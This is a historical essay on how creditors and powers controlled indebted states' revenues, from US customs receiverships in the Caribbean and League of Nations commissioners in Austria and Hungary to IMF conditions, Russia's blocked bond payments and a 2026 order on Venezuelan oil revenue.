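- Peru excluded contracts that sent disputes to the local courts, which protected its Calvo clauses. Uruguay claimed a right to refuse arbitration under such a contract, or where its constitution already required local jurisdiction.
- The Dominican Republic objected to the exception for a debtor that prevents a *compromis*. A government that was only bargaining over the terms of arbitration might find itself accused of blocking it.

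These objections were reasonable, but compulsory arbitration could also benefit debtors. The mixed commissions had cut the claims against Venezuela to less than a fifth of what foreigners demanded. If the creditors had arbitrated first, Venezuela might have obtained the same reduction without losing its navy.

### Ratification and conduct before 1914

Twenty states had joined the convention by the outbreak of war in August 1914, including Britain, Germany, France and the United States. Italy signed but never ratified. The United States attached an understanding that disputes could go to the permanent court at The Hague only under a separate arbitration agreement, so ratifying did not commit it to appear there.

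Only six of the twenty contracting states were Latin American or Caribbean: El Salvador, Guatemala, Haiti, Mexico, Nicaragua and Panama. El Salvador, Guatemala and Nicaragua adopted Argentina's two reservations almost word for word. Argentina and nine other signatories from the region never ratified the convention, and Venezuela did not sign it. The convention bound the contracting states only toward one another, so Britain could have blockaded Venezuela again in 1910 without breaking it.

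European navies did not repeat the Venezuelan blockade in the Americas before 1914, but this is weak evidence that the convention restrained them. By then the United States was dealing with the region's defaulters itself, and its navy was growing. Britain also still used threats. In 1913 it sent a warship to press Guatemala to restore a coffee duty pledged to British bondholders, and Guatemala gave way. Both countries had ratified the convention, and Guatemala's reservation ruled out force over bonds altogether. But the convention banned recourse to armed force without mentioning threats, and Britain did not have to fire.

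Creditors could also obtain control of customs by agreement. The United States negotiated loan treaties with Honduras and Nicaragua in 1911. *Proposed loan conventions between the United States and Honduras*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, compares them with the treaty already in force with the Dominican Republic. The loans had first claim on all customs receipts, and the treaties limited the debtors' freedom to change their tariffs. The article questions whether the limit was necessary, since a government could harm the lenders only by destroying its own main source of income.

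## United States customs receiverships in the Caribbean, 1904–1947

The 1911 loan treaties with Honduras and Nicaragua followed the model of the customs receivership the United States already ran in the Dominican Republic. Arroyo and Maurer (2013), in *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, count eight Latin American countries, plus Liberia, where Americans took over customs or other taxes between 1904 and the Great Depression. Bondholders welcomed the policy, but most of the receiverships failed to raise revenue.

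### The Roosevelt Corollary

President Theodore Roosevelt announced the policy in his message to Congress of 6 December 1904. It became known as the Roosevelt Corollary because he presented it as a consequence of the Monroe Doctrine. In the text reproduced in the National Archives' *Theodore Roosevelt's Corollary to the Monroe Doctrine (1905)*, he promised that a country need fear no interference if it "keeps order and pays its obligations". He said that "chronic wrongdoing", or a government too weak to keep order, might require intervention by "some civilized nation", and that in the Western Hemisphere the Monroe Doctrine might force the United States to exercise "an international police power". Roosevelt said it would do so only as a last resort, when a country had violated American rights or had "invited foreign aggression".

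Unpaid debts mattered to the United States because they gave European navies a reason to cross the Atlantic. The Monroe Doctrine opposed European conquest, but a navy that seized a customs house to collect a debt might stay for decades. Roosevelt had accepted the blockade of Venezuela, but by the end of 1904, after the Hague award in favour of the blockading powers, he wanted to prevent another. To keep European creditors out, the United States had to offer them another way to collect. The Spectator (1905) explained in January that Washington would neither permit European interference nor let any small republic make it necessary.

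### The scramble for Dominican customs

By 1904 the Dominican Republic owed about $32 million, according to American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution The dominican receivership*. Investors in France, Belgium, Italy and Germany held parts of the debt. The largest creditor was the San Domingo Improvement Company of New York, which represented American and British capital. In the 1890s the company lent to the dictator Ulises Heureaux and collected customs duties for him, but a later government expelled it from the customs houses in 1901.

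The US government took up the company's case and obtained arbitration. By late 1904 the company was back in charge of customs at Puerto Plata and Monte Cristi, on the north coast. European creditors protested that earlier governments had already pledged the same revenues to them. Two years after the blockade of Venezuela, the Dominican Republic was another debtor with several foreign claimants and too few customs houses to satisfy them all.

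American officials had concerns besides debt. American owners of sugar plantations and railways wanted an end to the country's civil war, partly because they feared the government would seize their property to fund it. In February 1904 American agents also intercepted a letter in which a rebel general asked the German consul for military aid. Marines landed for five weeks that winter, but the recent war in the Philippines had left the American public with little desire for another occupation.

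A customs receivership in the Dominican Republic seemed to offer the United States control, but accounts differ on who pushed for it. American Foreign Relations says that the Dominican president, Carlos Morales, invited the Americans in with the encouragement of the American minister, Thomas Dawson. Arroyo and Maurer credit American naval officers with the idea and say that Morales had to plead with Washington to accept. He had good reason to, because rebels were trying to overthrow him and American guards at the ports would keep the customs money from them.

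### How the customs money was divided

The two governments reached an agreement in January 1905 and signed it again as a treaty on 4 February, after senators complained that Roosevelt was bypassing them. Democrats then blocked the treaty. In Roosevelt (1905), *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Alvey A. Adee*, dated 28 March, the president ordered the State Department to go ahead anyway. The department would nominate Americans to collect the customs, and the creditors would take no further steps until the Senate decided.

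The Dominican government received 45 per cent of the receipts. The other 55 per cent, less the cost of collection, went to a New York bank. If the Senate approved the treaty, the creditors would share this money, and if it rejected the treaty, the Dominicans would get it back. The interim arrangement lasted 28 months, according to the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*.

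During that time the creditors agreed to reduce their claims from over $30 million to $17 million. The Dominican government sold $20 million of new bonds in the United States to pay them and build public works. *The Convention of 1907 Between the United States and the Dominican Republic* dates the Senate's approval of a new treaty to 25 February 1907. The United States would have examined the claims and decided which were just under the 1905 treaty, but under the new one it only collected customs for the new loan.

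The new treaty also replaced the percentage split with a fixed payment. The receiver first covered his costs, normally limited to 5 per cent of receipts. He then sent the loan's agent in New York $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. Interest on $20 million at 5 per cent took $1 million of this, leaving $200,000 to redeem bonds. If receipts exceeded $3 million in a year, half the excess also went to redemption. The Dominican government received the rest.

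If customs brought in $3 million in a year and collection costs were 5 per cent of that, the government would receive $1.35 million under the 1905 arrangement. The other $1.65 million would cover the $150,000 in costs and leave $1.5 million for the creditors. Under the 1907 treaty, the receiver would take $150,000 for costs and $1.2 million for the loan, and the government would receive $1.65 million. The table shows the same calculation for a poor year and a good one.

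| Customs receipts | Government, 1905 terms | Creditors, 1905 terms | Government, 1907 terms | Creditors, 1907 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $0.90m | $1.00m | $0.70m | $1.20m |
| $3m | $1.35m | $1.50m | $1.65m | $1.20m |
| $4m | $1.80m | $2.00m | $2.10m | $1.70m |

The Dominican government did better under the 1907 treaty whenever receipts exceeded $2.4 million, but it bore the whole loss in a bad year. Until it repaid the bonds, it needed American consent to borrow more or change its import duties.

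### Guards, cutters and rebels

A retired American colonel, George Colton, took charge of Dominican customs in 1905. He found nobody patrolling the 150-mile border with Haiti. His staff organised an armed frontier guard and paid its men $300 a year, about three times a Dominican soldier's wage. They also bought four gunboats for $73,489 to chase smugglers at sea. Port officials had to send samples of every cargo to the central office, which made it harder for an importer and a local inspector to agree on a false description.

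Arroyo and Maurer attribute the rise in Dominican customs revenue to a drop in rebel attacks on customs houses. Rebels had paid for their wars by capturing customs houses, and they mostly stopped attacking them once Americans worked inside and American gunboats patrolled the coast. The American press credited the new managers, and the receivership probably did reduce smuggling too. But a country whose customs houses were not under attack could not expect the same gain in revenue.

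### The occupation of 1916

The Dominican Republic had about four years of solvency and political calm after the treaty. Then assassins killed President Ramón Cáceres in November 1911, and civil war returned in 1912. The rebels could no longer seize customs money, so they raised funds in the countryside.

Washington responded by asking for more control, including an American financial adviser and an American-led police force. When another revolt broke out in 1916, marines landed. That August the receivership stopped paying the Dominican government its share of the customs revenue to make a new president accept the American demands, but he refused. In November the US Navy proclaimed a military government, on the grounds that the Dominicans had broken the 1907 treaty by increasing their debt without permission.

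According to *The United States and the Dominican Republic*, naval officers ran the Dominican government for six years. It blames this on both the country's unstable politics and its penetration by American financiers. Guerrillas fought the marines in the eastern sugar districts until 1922. The marines left in 1924, but the receivership continued under a new treaty.

### Nicaragua and its bankers

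In Nicaragua, American investors complained before any receivership existed. Arroyo and Maurer write that the United States helped to overthrow President José Santos Zelaya in 1909 at the investors' request. The new government wanted American money and hinted that it might tax American property heavily if the money did not come. Its loan treaty of June 1911 stalled in the US Senate, as the first Dominican treaty had, so President William Howard Taft approved a receivership without a treaty. Clifford Ham became collector of customs and controlled the customs service's regulations but not the tariff.

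Private banks played a larger part in Nicaragua than in the Dominican Republic. The New York banks Brown Brothers and J. & W. Seligman made short-term loans secured on customs revenue and reorganised the currency. They also acquired majority stakes in the national bank and the state railway.

Nicaragua's customs revenue was not enough to keep its government going. The United States paid the government $3 million for the right to build a canal, the lease of two islands, and a site for a naval base. It never built the canal or the base, and much of the money went to Nicaragua's creditors. US Marines put down a revolt in 1912, and a small guard stayed in the capital until 1925. The Marines returned within two years and fought a rebellion led by Augusto Sandino, which they never defeated.

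### Haiti: control of the whole budget

American financial control went furthest in Haiti. The National City Bank of New York owned part of Haiti's national bank, and a National City vice-president advised the State Department on the country. In December 1914, at the bankers' request, marines carried $500,000 in gold from the national bank to a warship bound for New York. The following July, a crowd in Port-au-Prince killed President Vilbrun Guillaume Sam, and marines landed and began a long occupation.

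A treaty signed that September put Americans in charge of Haiti's customs, public health and a new police force, the Gendarmerie, and created the post of financial adviser. *The U.S. Plan for Venezuela Has a Precedent. It's Not Good* (Stuenkel and Feinberg, 2026) describes the adviser as the final authority over the national budget. Haitian ministers needed an American's approval for their spending, while Dominican ministers could decide how to spend what the receiver sent them. In 1920 the adviser, John McIlhenny, held back the salaries of the president and his ministers until they accepted measures that the Americans wanted, some of which favoured the National City Bank. Two years later Haiti borrowed $16 million in New York and used much of it to pay off French bondholders.

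The occupation's road-building caused the most suffering. In 1916 the Gendarmerie revived the *corvée*, an old Haitian law that required peasants to work on local roads or pay a tax. Gendarmes took men far from their homes, sometimes roped together, and kept them longer than the law allowed. The Americans officially ended the practice in October 1918, but it continued in parts of the north and centre.

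By then a rebellion had begun under Charlemagne Péralte, a former officer who had escaped while serving a sentence of hard labour. Marines disguised as rebels entered his camp and killed him in the autumn of 1919, and the fighting ended the next year. More than 2,000 Haitians died, according to official American counts.

### Bond prices after the Corollary

Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, used bond prices to measure how investors judged the policy, and found that the average price of government bonds from countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74 per cent. Bonds in default sold cheaply, so a large percentage rise could be a modest sum. A bond priced at £20, for example, would have risen to about £35. The figure covers the response to both Roosevelt's announcement and the actions that made it credible, so it does not show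 the effect of the announcement alone.

Mitchener and Weidenmier conclude that the United States provided financial stability and peace as public goods, meaning benefits that other countries could enjoy without paying for them. Critics reply that the study leaves out the harm the interventions did. A study of bond prices is bound to omit such harm, because a bond's price reflects what its owner expects to receive. Forced labor on Haiti's roads, for example, affected the price only if it made payment less likely.

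### Did receiverships raise revenue?

American officials hoped the receiverships would do more than repay debt. They believed that Latin American governments were unstable because they were poor, and poor because their tax collectors were corrupt. They expected foreign managers, who had no local friends to reward, to collect more revenue. The government could then borrow cheaply, build roads and schools, and stop seizing property or defaulting.

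Arroyo and Maurer tested this with figures for 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries from 1899 to 1931, eight of which had receiverships for part of the period. They compared each country's revenue with and without a receivership, allowing for changes that affected every country in the same year. Some versions of the comparison also accounted for the First World War and export and import prices.

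Revenue was lower under receiverships in every version of the estimates. The estimates adjusted for war and prices imply that customs revenue was about 67 per cent lower and total revenue about 61 per cent lower.

Countries may have accepted receiverships because their revenue was already falling, so Arroyo and Maurer allowed for revenue trends in the three years before each receivership. They also used a country's distance from New York, its loans from American banks and American investment in its mines, oil or plantations to predict where receiverships would occur. The estimated effect on revenue stayed negative. But American loans and mines could have affected revenue directly, so they are imperfect for isolating the effect of a receivership.

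The estimates are also too large to take literally. One version implies that receiverships reduced total revenue by 99 per cent. Arroyo and Maurer found no significant fall in trade with the United States, so for that to be true, receivers would have had to lose most of the duties on roughly the same amount of trade. Their case histories describe a much milder outcome, in which revenue failed to grow. The study is good evidence that receiverships did not generally increase revenue, but only weak evidence that they made it collapse.

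The case histories also show how American managers failed. Charles Magoon, who governed Cuba from 1906 to 1909, handed out government jobs to keep rival politicians quiet. In Panama, President Belisario Porras got around the American fiscal agent by letting ministers draw money from the treasury themselves. William Cumberland, an economics professor who ran Peru's customs in the early 1920s, sacked corrupt officials, but some stayed at their desks and lived on bribes, and one challenged him to a duel.

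Bolivia's revenue rose after 1923 under a commission on which New York banks chose two of the three members, but the rise is weak evidence of the commission's success. Higher taxes and a one-off payment from a mining company's incorporation produced at least two-thirds of the increase in the first two years. Back taxes recovered through audits made up only 2.4 per cent of the commission's collections from 1923 to 1930.

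### Why bondholders gained anyway

Bondholders care about how much of the revenue reaches them. Suppose a government collects $3 million and pays its bondholders $200,000. A receiver then takes over, collects only $2.7 million and pays them $1.2 million. Revenue has fallen by 10 per cent, but the bondholders receive six times as much. Investors who expected this would have bid up the bonds long before anyone knew how well the receiver would collect duties.

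The Corollary could also help bondholders in countries that never had a receiver. *Empire Lite*, which reviews a book by Maurer in the New Rambler Review, describes loan contracts that sent disputes to senior American officials and provided for a receivership if the debtor stopped paying. Costa Rica signed such contracts in 1911 and 1926. According to Arroyo and Maurer's figures, its borrowing cost fell from 6.8 to 3.7 per cent between December 1914 and May 1928. Over the same period, the cost fell only from 7.7 to 6.6 per cent for Nicaragua, which had a receiver, and from 8.4 to 7.0 per cent for Guatemala, which had rejected a receivership in 1913. Many things affected these rates, but the presence of an American receiver was evidently not the main one.

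Lenders also found cheaper ways to collect pledged revenue. Under a 1926 loan contract, Honduras imposed a 3 per cent export tax that exporters paid by buying stamps. Only the National City Bank in New York sold the stamps, and the United States agreed to turn away Honduran goods that lacked them. The bank thus collected the tax without sending anyone to Honduras.

The United States never tried to impose a receivership on Argentina or Brazil, although both had defaulted in the 1890s. Politicians in those countries would not have asked for one, and both countries were buying modern battleships. The United States could have beaten either navy, but it would have had to fight a full-scale war and might have driven its opponent into an alliance with Germany.

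### The Good Neighbor Policy

The original reason for the Corollary weakened after the First World War. Germany had lost its fleet, and Britain, France and Italy owed the United States money. Americans were also dying in the occupations, which caused resentment across Latin America. A 1928 State Department memorandum concluded that the Monroe Doctrine did not justify the Corollary, because the Doctrine concerned Europe's conduct towards the Americas and not that of the United States.

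Franklin D. Roosevelt, who became president in 1933, promised to be a good neighbour and renounced armed intervention. The marines had left Nicaragua that January, and they left Haiti in August 1934. Stuenkel and Feinberg, writing just after the United States announced its plan to control Venezuela's oil revenue, attribute this change in policy to the receiverships' accumulated failures. They add that even American investors seldom gained much in the long run.

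Washington gave up financial control more slowly than it withdrew its troops, because bondholders' contracts still relied on that control. It relaxed repayment first. When customs receipts collapsed in the Depression, it let the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo stop redeeming his country's bonds in 1931 and spend the money on his government. A treaty signed in 1940 returned customs collection to Dominican officials. Haiti abolished the post of American fiscal representative in 1941, but Americans kept seats on the board of its national bank until the government had dealt with the remaining bonds. Both countries paid off their American loans in 1947.

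## League of Nations commissioners in Austria and Hungary, 1922–1926

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, arranged foreign loans for Austria in 1923 and Hungary in 1924. It sent each country a commissioner-general who decided when the government could spend the money. Both had been on the losing side in the First World War, and both asked for the loans because their currencies were collapsing. The League had no soldiers of its own, unlike the United States, which could back its customs receivers in the Caribbean with marines.

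### Austria's hyperinflation

The peace treaty of 1919 turned Austria from the centre of an empire of some 50 million people into a republic of 6.5 million. The new state kept most of the imperial officials in Vienna and had to buy food and coal from neighbours that now had their own tariffs. Deak (2010), in *Dismantling Empire*, reports that the government planned to spend 70.6 billion crowns in the year to June 1921 but expected to collect less than 30 billion. It printed money to cover much of the difference. In the first eight months of 1922, the value of notes in circulation rose from 174 billion crowns to more than 1 trillion.

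*Projet de loi* (de Wouters d'Oplinter, 1923), a report to the Belgian parliament, tracks the fall of the crown against the Swiss franc. One hundred francs cost 567 crowns in July 1919, 12,200 two years later, and about 360,000 in July 1922.

Most economists at the time blamed the fall of the Austrian crown on either the printing of money or an economy too small to support itself. Kolasa (2019), reviewing Nathan Marcus's *Austrian Reconstruction and the Collapse of Global Finance, 1921-1931*, describes a third explanation, that people who expected the crown to fall moved their savings abroad, which made it fall. The printing still mattered because it gave savers good reason to expect the crown to fall.

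Austria could not resolve its financial crisis by borrowing because it had nothing left to pledge as security. The peace treaty gave the Allied governments first claim on its assets for war reparations, and Austria also owed them for food relief and occupation costs. In 1921 the League's financial experts asked these governments to suspend their claims. Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed, but the United States, Romania and Yugoslavia did not agree in time. In February 1922 Britain, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia lent Austria money, most of which it soon spent.

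The Reparation Commission, which managed the Allies' claims, agreed in principle that July to release the customs and tobacco revenues as security for a loan, according to Hansard. Private banks still held back because they saw that a new loan might only cover a few more months of deficits. In August they asked for Allied guarantees before they would support a new central bank.

Austria's chancellor, Ignaz Seipel, asked London for £15 million. The Allies refused on 15 August and referred the problem to the League. Seipel then visited Italy, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and signalled that Austria might attach itself to one of its neighbours. On 6 September he told the League in Geneva that Austria's collapse would tear a hole in the middle of the map of Europe. None of the neighbours wanted another to absorb Austria, and the League set up a committee on the country on 7 September.

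### The Geneva Protocols

Britain, France, Italy, Czechoslovakia and Austria signed three agreements on 4 October 1922:

- Under Protocol I, the four powers promised to respect Austria's independence and seek no special economic advantage there. Austria promised not to give up its independence, which ruled out union with Germany.
- Protocol II allowed a loan of up to 650 million gold crowns, about £27 million. (A gold crown had the value of the pre-war currency.) Austria could use 520 million to cover two years of deficits, and the rest was to repay earlier advances.
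- Protocol III committed Austria to balance its budget within two years under a commissioner-general. It also had to set up an independent central bank and stop printing money to pay its bills.

Austria pledged its customs duties and tobacco monopoly as security for the loan. Britain, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia guaranteed about 80 per cent of it and invited other states to guarantee the rest. When the main bonds went on sale in 1923, Britain, France and Czechoslovakia each guaranteed 24.5 per cent, Italy 20.5, Belgium and Sweden 2 each, and Denmark and the Netherlands 1 each. Unlike the guarantors of Greece's loan in 1898, each government was liable only for its own share.

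Investors in eleven financial centres bought the twenty-year bonds. Austria-Forum's *Völkerbundanleihe* puts the net proceeds at 611 million gold crowns and the effective yield at 8.6 to 10.2 per cent. American bankers led by J. P. Morgan took $25 million of the $130 million total, according to the press report *Saving Austria*.

The guarantors formed a Committee of Control, but it could not give Austria orders. If it suspected abuse, it could appeal to the League's Council, which had to decide without delay (terms reprinted in League of Nations, *List of Conventions with Indication of the Relevant Articles*, 1945). In *Austria, the League of Nations, and the Birth of Multilateral Financial Control*, Marcus argues that this arrangement kept both bondholders and neighbouring governments from running Austria for their own ends.

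### How Zimmerman controlled the money

The League chose Alfred Zimmerman, a former mayor of Rotterdam, as commissioner-general. He reached Vienna in December 1922 and controlled the government's money in four steps:

1. The government sent him a budget for the coming month, which he checked against the reform programme.
2. Customs and tobacco receipts went into an account that only he could draw on. He kept what the loan payments required and passed the rest to the treasury.
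3. The loan money went into another account under his control. He released enough to cover the deficit he had approved for the month.
4. He reported to the League every month. If the government fell behind on its reforms, he could hold back the next release.

Suppose the pledged revenues brought in 15 million gold crowns in a month and the loan payments took 6 million. Zimmerman would pass on the remaining 9 million. If that sum and all other taxes still fell 10 million short of the approved spending, he would release 10 million from the loan.

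Unlike the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, Zimmerman did not collect taxes. He had the most power while Austria was running a deficit. Once taxes covered its spending, Austria needed the loan money less, though he still held the pledged revenues.

The reforms required laws that parliament might have rejected one by one. Baltner, writing for a left-wing Austrian history society, stresses that parliament had to let the government make budget cuts without its approval. This constitutional change needed a two-thirds majority, so Seipel needed votes from the opposition Social Democrats. They got a compromise in November 1922, in which the government shared its new powers with a council of party representatives.

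### Dismissals, prices and unemployment

The programme called for Austria to dismiss 100,000 public employees, about a third of the total. The League's experts had found that the state's enterprises lost 170 million gold crowns a year, of which the railways lost 124 million. The government had dismissed 25,000 people by January 1923 and 96,613 by December 1925, more than half of them railway employees. Deak adds that the cuts followed mechanical rules. The government automatically dismissed officials who had reached 54, even if they had served less than thirty years. The Ministry of Social Affairs lost more than half its officials.

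Inflation ended before most of these people lost their jobs. The crown stopped falling in late August 1922, as the League took up Austria's case, and prices stopped rising soon afterwards. Marcus thinks Austrians came to trust the plan only after the compromise in parliament that November. Both dates came before Zimmerman had released any money. The prospect of a loan and an end to money printing evidently mattered more than his monthly reviews, although investors might not have lent without them.

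Stable money also helped the budget. During the inflation, taxes had lost much of their value between assessment and payment. Revenue now recovered quickly, and in 1924 Sir Arthur Salter, head of the League's economic and financial section, reported that Austria would not need the whole loan to cover its deficits.

The League was less pleased with how Austria balanced the budget. The League had planned for annual spending of 350 million gold crowns but accepted 495 million in September 1924. Zimmerman kept demanding spending cuts. Time's *Austria Perils Exist* summarises one of his reports as warning that control could never end if Austrians kept up their "reckless strikes and fevered frivolities".

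Austria lost money on the unspent part of its loan. According to Austria-Forum, it had to deposit about half of the proceeds with foreign banks at 3 to 4 per cent while paying its bondholders more than twice that rate. On 305 million gold crowns, the difference came to between 14 million and 22 million a year. In 1925 the League's financial committee refused to allow a further loan to electrify the railways.

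The average number of people receiving unemployment relief rose from about 50,000 in 1922 to 110,000 in 1923 and more than 175,000 in 1926. The dismissals and the tight budget contributed, but some of the rise would have come with any successful stabilisation, because Austrian manufacturers could sell abroad at very low prices only while the crown was falling.

### Hungary's loan and reparations

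Hungary had also paid its bills by printing money, and its prime minister, István Bethlen, asked the League for a loan like Austria's. Reparations were a greater obstacle than they had been for Austria. Romania, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which had taken much of Hungary's former territory, wanted part of any loan as reparations. Investors had little reason to lend Hungary money that would go to other creditors.

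Under a settlement in early 1924, the Reparation Commission gave up its claim on the revenues that Hungary needed to pledge, and limited reparations to about £8 million over twenty years. The payments would average £400,000 a year, and the commissioner-general could reduce them if they threatened Hungary's finances. The League thus protected the new bondholders partly at the expense of the older creditors, which were governments.

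The loan to Hungary was for 250 million gold crowns, about £10 million or $50 million. Hungary pledged its customs, its tobacco and salt monopolies and its sugar tax, but no government guaranteed the bonds. Instead, the League's Council appointed trustees to protect the bondholders. If the pledged revenues fell below 150 per cent of the yearly loan payments, the trustees could demand that Hungary pledge more. Hungary could appeal against such a demand to the Council within fourteen days. After full control of Hungary's finances ended, the Council could restore it once it had heard the government's side.

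Hungary seems to have paid about one percentage point more than Austria to borrow because its loan had no guarantee. In London, Hungary sold 7.5 per cent bonds at 88 per cent of face value, so it paid 8.5 per cent a year on the price. Austria had sold 6 per cent bonds there at 80 per cent, so it paid 7.5 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the loans came a year apart and investors may have trusted one borrower more than the other.

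The League wanted a commissioner-general from a neutral country. According to *Private American help in the financial reconstruction of Central Europe*, it had tried to find an American for Vienna because an American would not represent a neighbour or a guarantor. For Budapest it found Jeremiah Smith, a Boston lawyer. *Time* reported that two better-known Americans had already turned the post down. The United States did not belong to the League, so Smith went as a private citizen.

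The Harvard Crimson exaggerated when it called Jeremiah Smith, a Harvard alumnus, the "virtual ruler of Hungary" in *Jeremiah Smith '92, Former University Football Manager, Wields Chief Political Power*. Smith controlled the loan money and the pledged revenues much as Zimmerman did, but Hungary soon needed little of the loan to cover its deficits. When control began in May 1924, the forecast for 1924–25 was a deficit of 99.9 million gold crowns, or about $20 million. The year ended in surplus, and Time reported that Smith expected a surplus of $5.5 million in 1925–26 instead of the forecast deficit of $10 million. The forecasts had evidently been too pessimistic, so the surpluses are weak evidence of Smith's own achievements.

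The League withdrew both commissioners in the summer of 1926. Zimmerman had served for three and a half years and Smith for about two.

### Did Austria and Hungary consent?

Many Austrian historians have described Zimmerman's control as a financial dictatorship. Marcus rejects this and the related charge of financial colonialism. In his account, the League needed a success to win respect, and the Austrian government needed someone to blame for unpopular cuts. Zimmerman sympathised with Seipel and mediated between Vienna and the League, although cartoonists drew him as a tyrant.

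Seipel's conduct supports the view that Austria's government used the League for its own purposes. In 1925, after the cuts, Austria handed the federal offices in the provinces to the provincial governments, most of which his Christian Social party controlled. The bondholders had no obvious interest in that change. But Kolasa objects that Marcus takes the need for severe cuts for granted, when some Austrian economists thought it was enough to balance the budget at a higher level of spending.

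In *The Meddlers*, the historian Jamie Martin emphasises how much the League drew on imperial practice. Harvard Magazine's *Reforming International Finance* (2023) summarises the book as showing that defeated European states now faced interference that powerful countries had previously reserved for places such as Egypt and China. CEU Review of Books' *The birth of global economic meddling* says Martin argues that bankers and experts repackaged imperial practices inside international institutions. The pledged customs, the tobacco monopoly and the foreign official who controlled an account all had precedents in the Ottoman Empire or Egypt. The League did not lend its own money, as Tocqueville21's *Other people's economies* points out, whereas the International Monetary Fund later did and set conditions directly.

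In *Jeremiah Smith, jr. and Hungary, 1924–1926*, Peterecz connects Smith's work with both official and unofficial American foreign policy. Peterecz has also called Hungary's relationship with the League a forced marriage. The phrase fits because the Hungarian government asked for a loan but could not get one until its former enemies released its revenues.

No foreign army forced Austria or Hungary to sign, and both parliaments approved the terms. But the alternative was currency collapse, and the Allies had helped create that choice by claiming both countries' assets for reparations. The peace treaty also barred Austria from joining Germany without the League's consent, though union might not have saved Austria, since Germany's own currency was collapsing in 1922. Seipel had some bargaining power because the Allies feared what would happen if Austria failed. He had asked London for £15 million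 and left Geneva with the promise of a £27 million loan.

Austria's consent to the political conditions, which outlasted Zimmerman, is harder to find. In 1931 Austria and Germany planned a customs union, and the League's Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether it was compatible with the peace treaty and Protocol I. The court ruled by eight votes to seven in *Customs Regime between Germany and Austria* (1931) that the union would break the protocol. Austria's largest bank had failed that May, and the government needed foreign help again. In July 1932 Austria agreed to accept a League representative again in return for another loan, and its lower house approved the agreement by a single vote.

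## Control over a debtor's payments since 1945

After the Second World War, governments gave up the legal right to collect debts by force, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) took over the League of Nations' practice of lending on conditions. The United States could still control other countries' payments, because most international debtors pay in dollars that pass through American banks. In 2022 it stopped Russia from paying its bondholders. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, and the United States took custody of the country's oil revenue and barred creditors from seizing it.

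### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, adopted in 1945, forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, whereas the 1907 convention had also let a creditor use it if the debtor refused arbitration. Under the Charter, Castro's refusal to arbitrate would not have justified the blockade of 1902. Britain could not lawfully have sent a warship to press Guatemala in 1913 either, because the Charter also forbids threats.

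Lawyers traditionally considered a treaty valid even if defeat or a blockade had forced a state to sign it. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) now makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by force, or the threat of force, in breach of the UN Charter. Venezuela could have used this rule to challenge the protocols it signed under blockade in 1903 if the rule covered treaties that old.

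Neither rule clearly covers economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention, nineteen African, Asian and Latin American states proposed adding economic pressure to article 52. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning it. A lender can therefore still offer a desperate government money on harsh terms, as the League did with Austria.

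### IMF conditions

The IMF, founded at the end of the war, lends to member governments that are running out of foreign currency. The government negotiates a programme with the IMF's staff and sets out its promises in a letter of intent. The promises usually include limits on the budget deficit and on central bank lending to the government, and a minimum level of foreign reserves. The IMF's executive board approves the loan and releases it in instalments.

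Suppose the IMF's board approves a loan of $3 billion over three years, in twelve instalments of $250 million. If the government breaks its deficit limit in the first year, the IMF can hold back the next instalment until the government corrects its policy or the board excuses the breach. Zimmerman used the same method in Vienna when he released the League loan month by month.

The IMF has less control than Zimmerman had because it does not normally receive a country's taxes. Its influence depends on the government's need for the next loan instalment, so a government that no longer needs the money can ignore its advice. The borrower is also a member with a vote, but each member's share of the votes depends largely on the size of its economy. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which require an 85 per cent majority.

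The IMF's role in collecting debts for private creditors has varied. Until 1989 it usually refused to lend to a government that had not reached an agreement with its commercial banks, which gave the banks a strong bargaining position. It then began lending to some governments that were still behind on those debts. Its estimates of how much debt a country can bear now often help a government argue for a larger reduction. Some of its programmes have been closer to the older commissions. Greece agreed with euro-area governments, under its second rescue in 2012, to pay each coming quarter's debt service into a separate account that its official lenders would monitor.

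### Russia's blocked payments

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. At first the US Treasury let Russia use frozen dollars to pay its bondholders. It stopped this on 4 April, when Russia owed about $649 million on two bonds. The Treasury wanted Russia either to default or to spend dollars it could otherwise have used for the war.

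Russia offered roubles, which the terms of those bonds did not allow. It had thirty days' grace before the missed payment became a formal default, and just before they ran out it paid with dollars from outside the frozen accounts. The Treasury then blocked such payments too, when it let a licence that had allowed Americans to receive Russian debt payments expire on 25 May. Russia sent about $100 million of interest to its own securities depository, but the money did not reach most foreign investors. When the grace period for that payment ended on 26 June, Russia defaulted on foreign-currency debt for the first time since the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' loans in 1918.

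Russia's finance ministry called the default artificial, which was partly fair, since Russia had the money and had tried to pay. The bondholders bore the immediate loss. The default itself probably did Russia little further harm, because sanctions had already shut it out of Western bond markets.

### Executive Order 14373

The American operation in Venezuela involved armed force, but the United States did not present it as debt collection. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, President Donald Trump blockaded all sanctioned oil tankers entering or leaving Venezuela, then sent troops "in support of law enforcement" to seize President Nicolás Maduro. American forces took Maduro to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and cooperated with Washington.

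Trump signed Executive Order 14373 on 9 January, six days after the raid. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026), covers money that the US government holds in Treasury accounts from Venezuela's sales of natural resources. It voids any court judgment, lien or seizure against that money unless the government permits it, and it overrides earlier contracts. The money remains Venezuela's property, but the Treasury may pay it out only as the Secretary of State directs.

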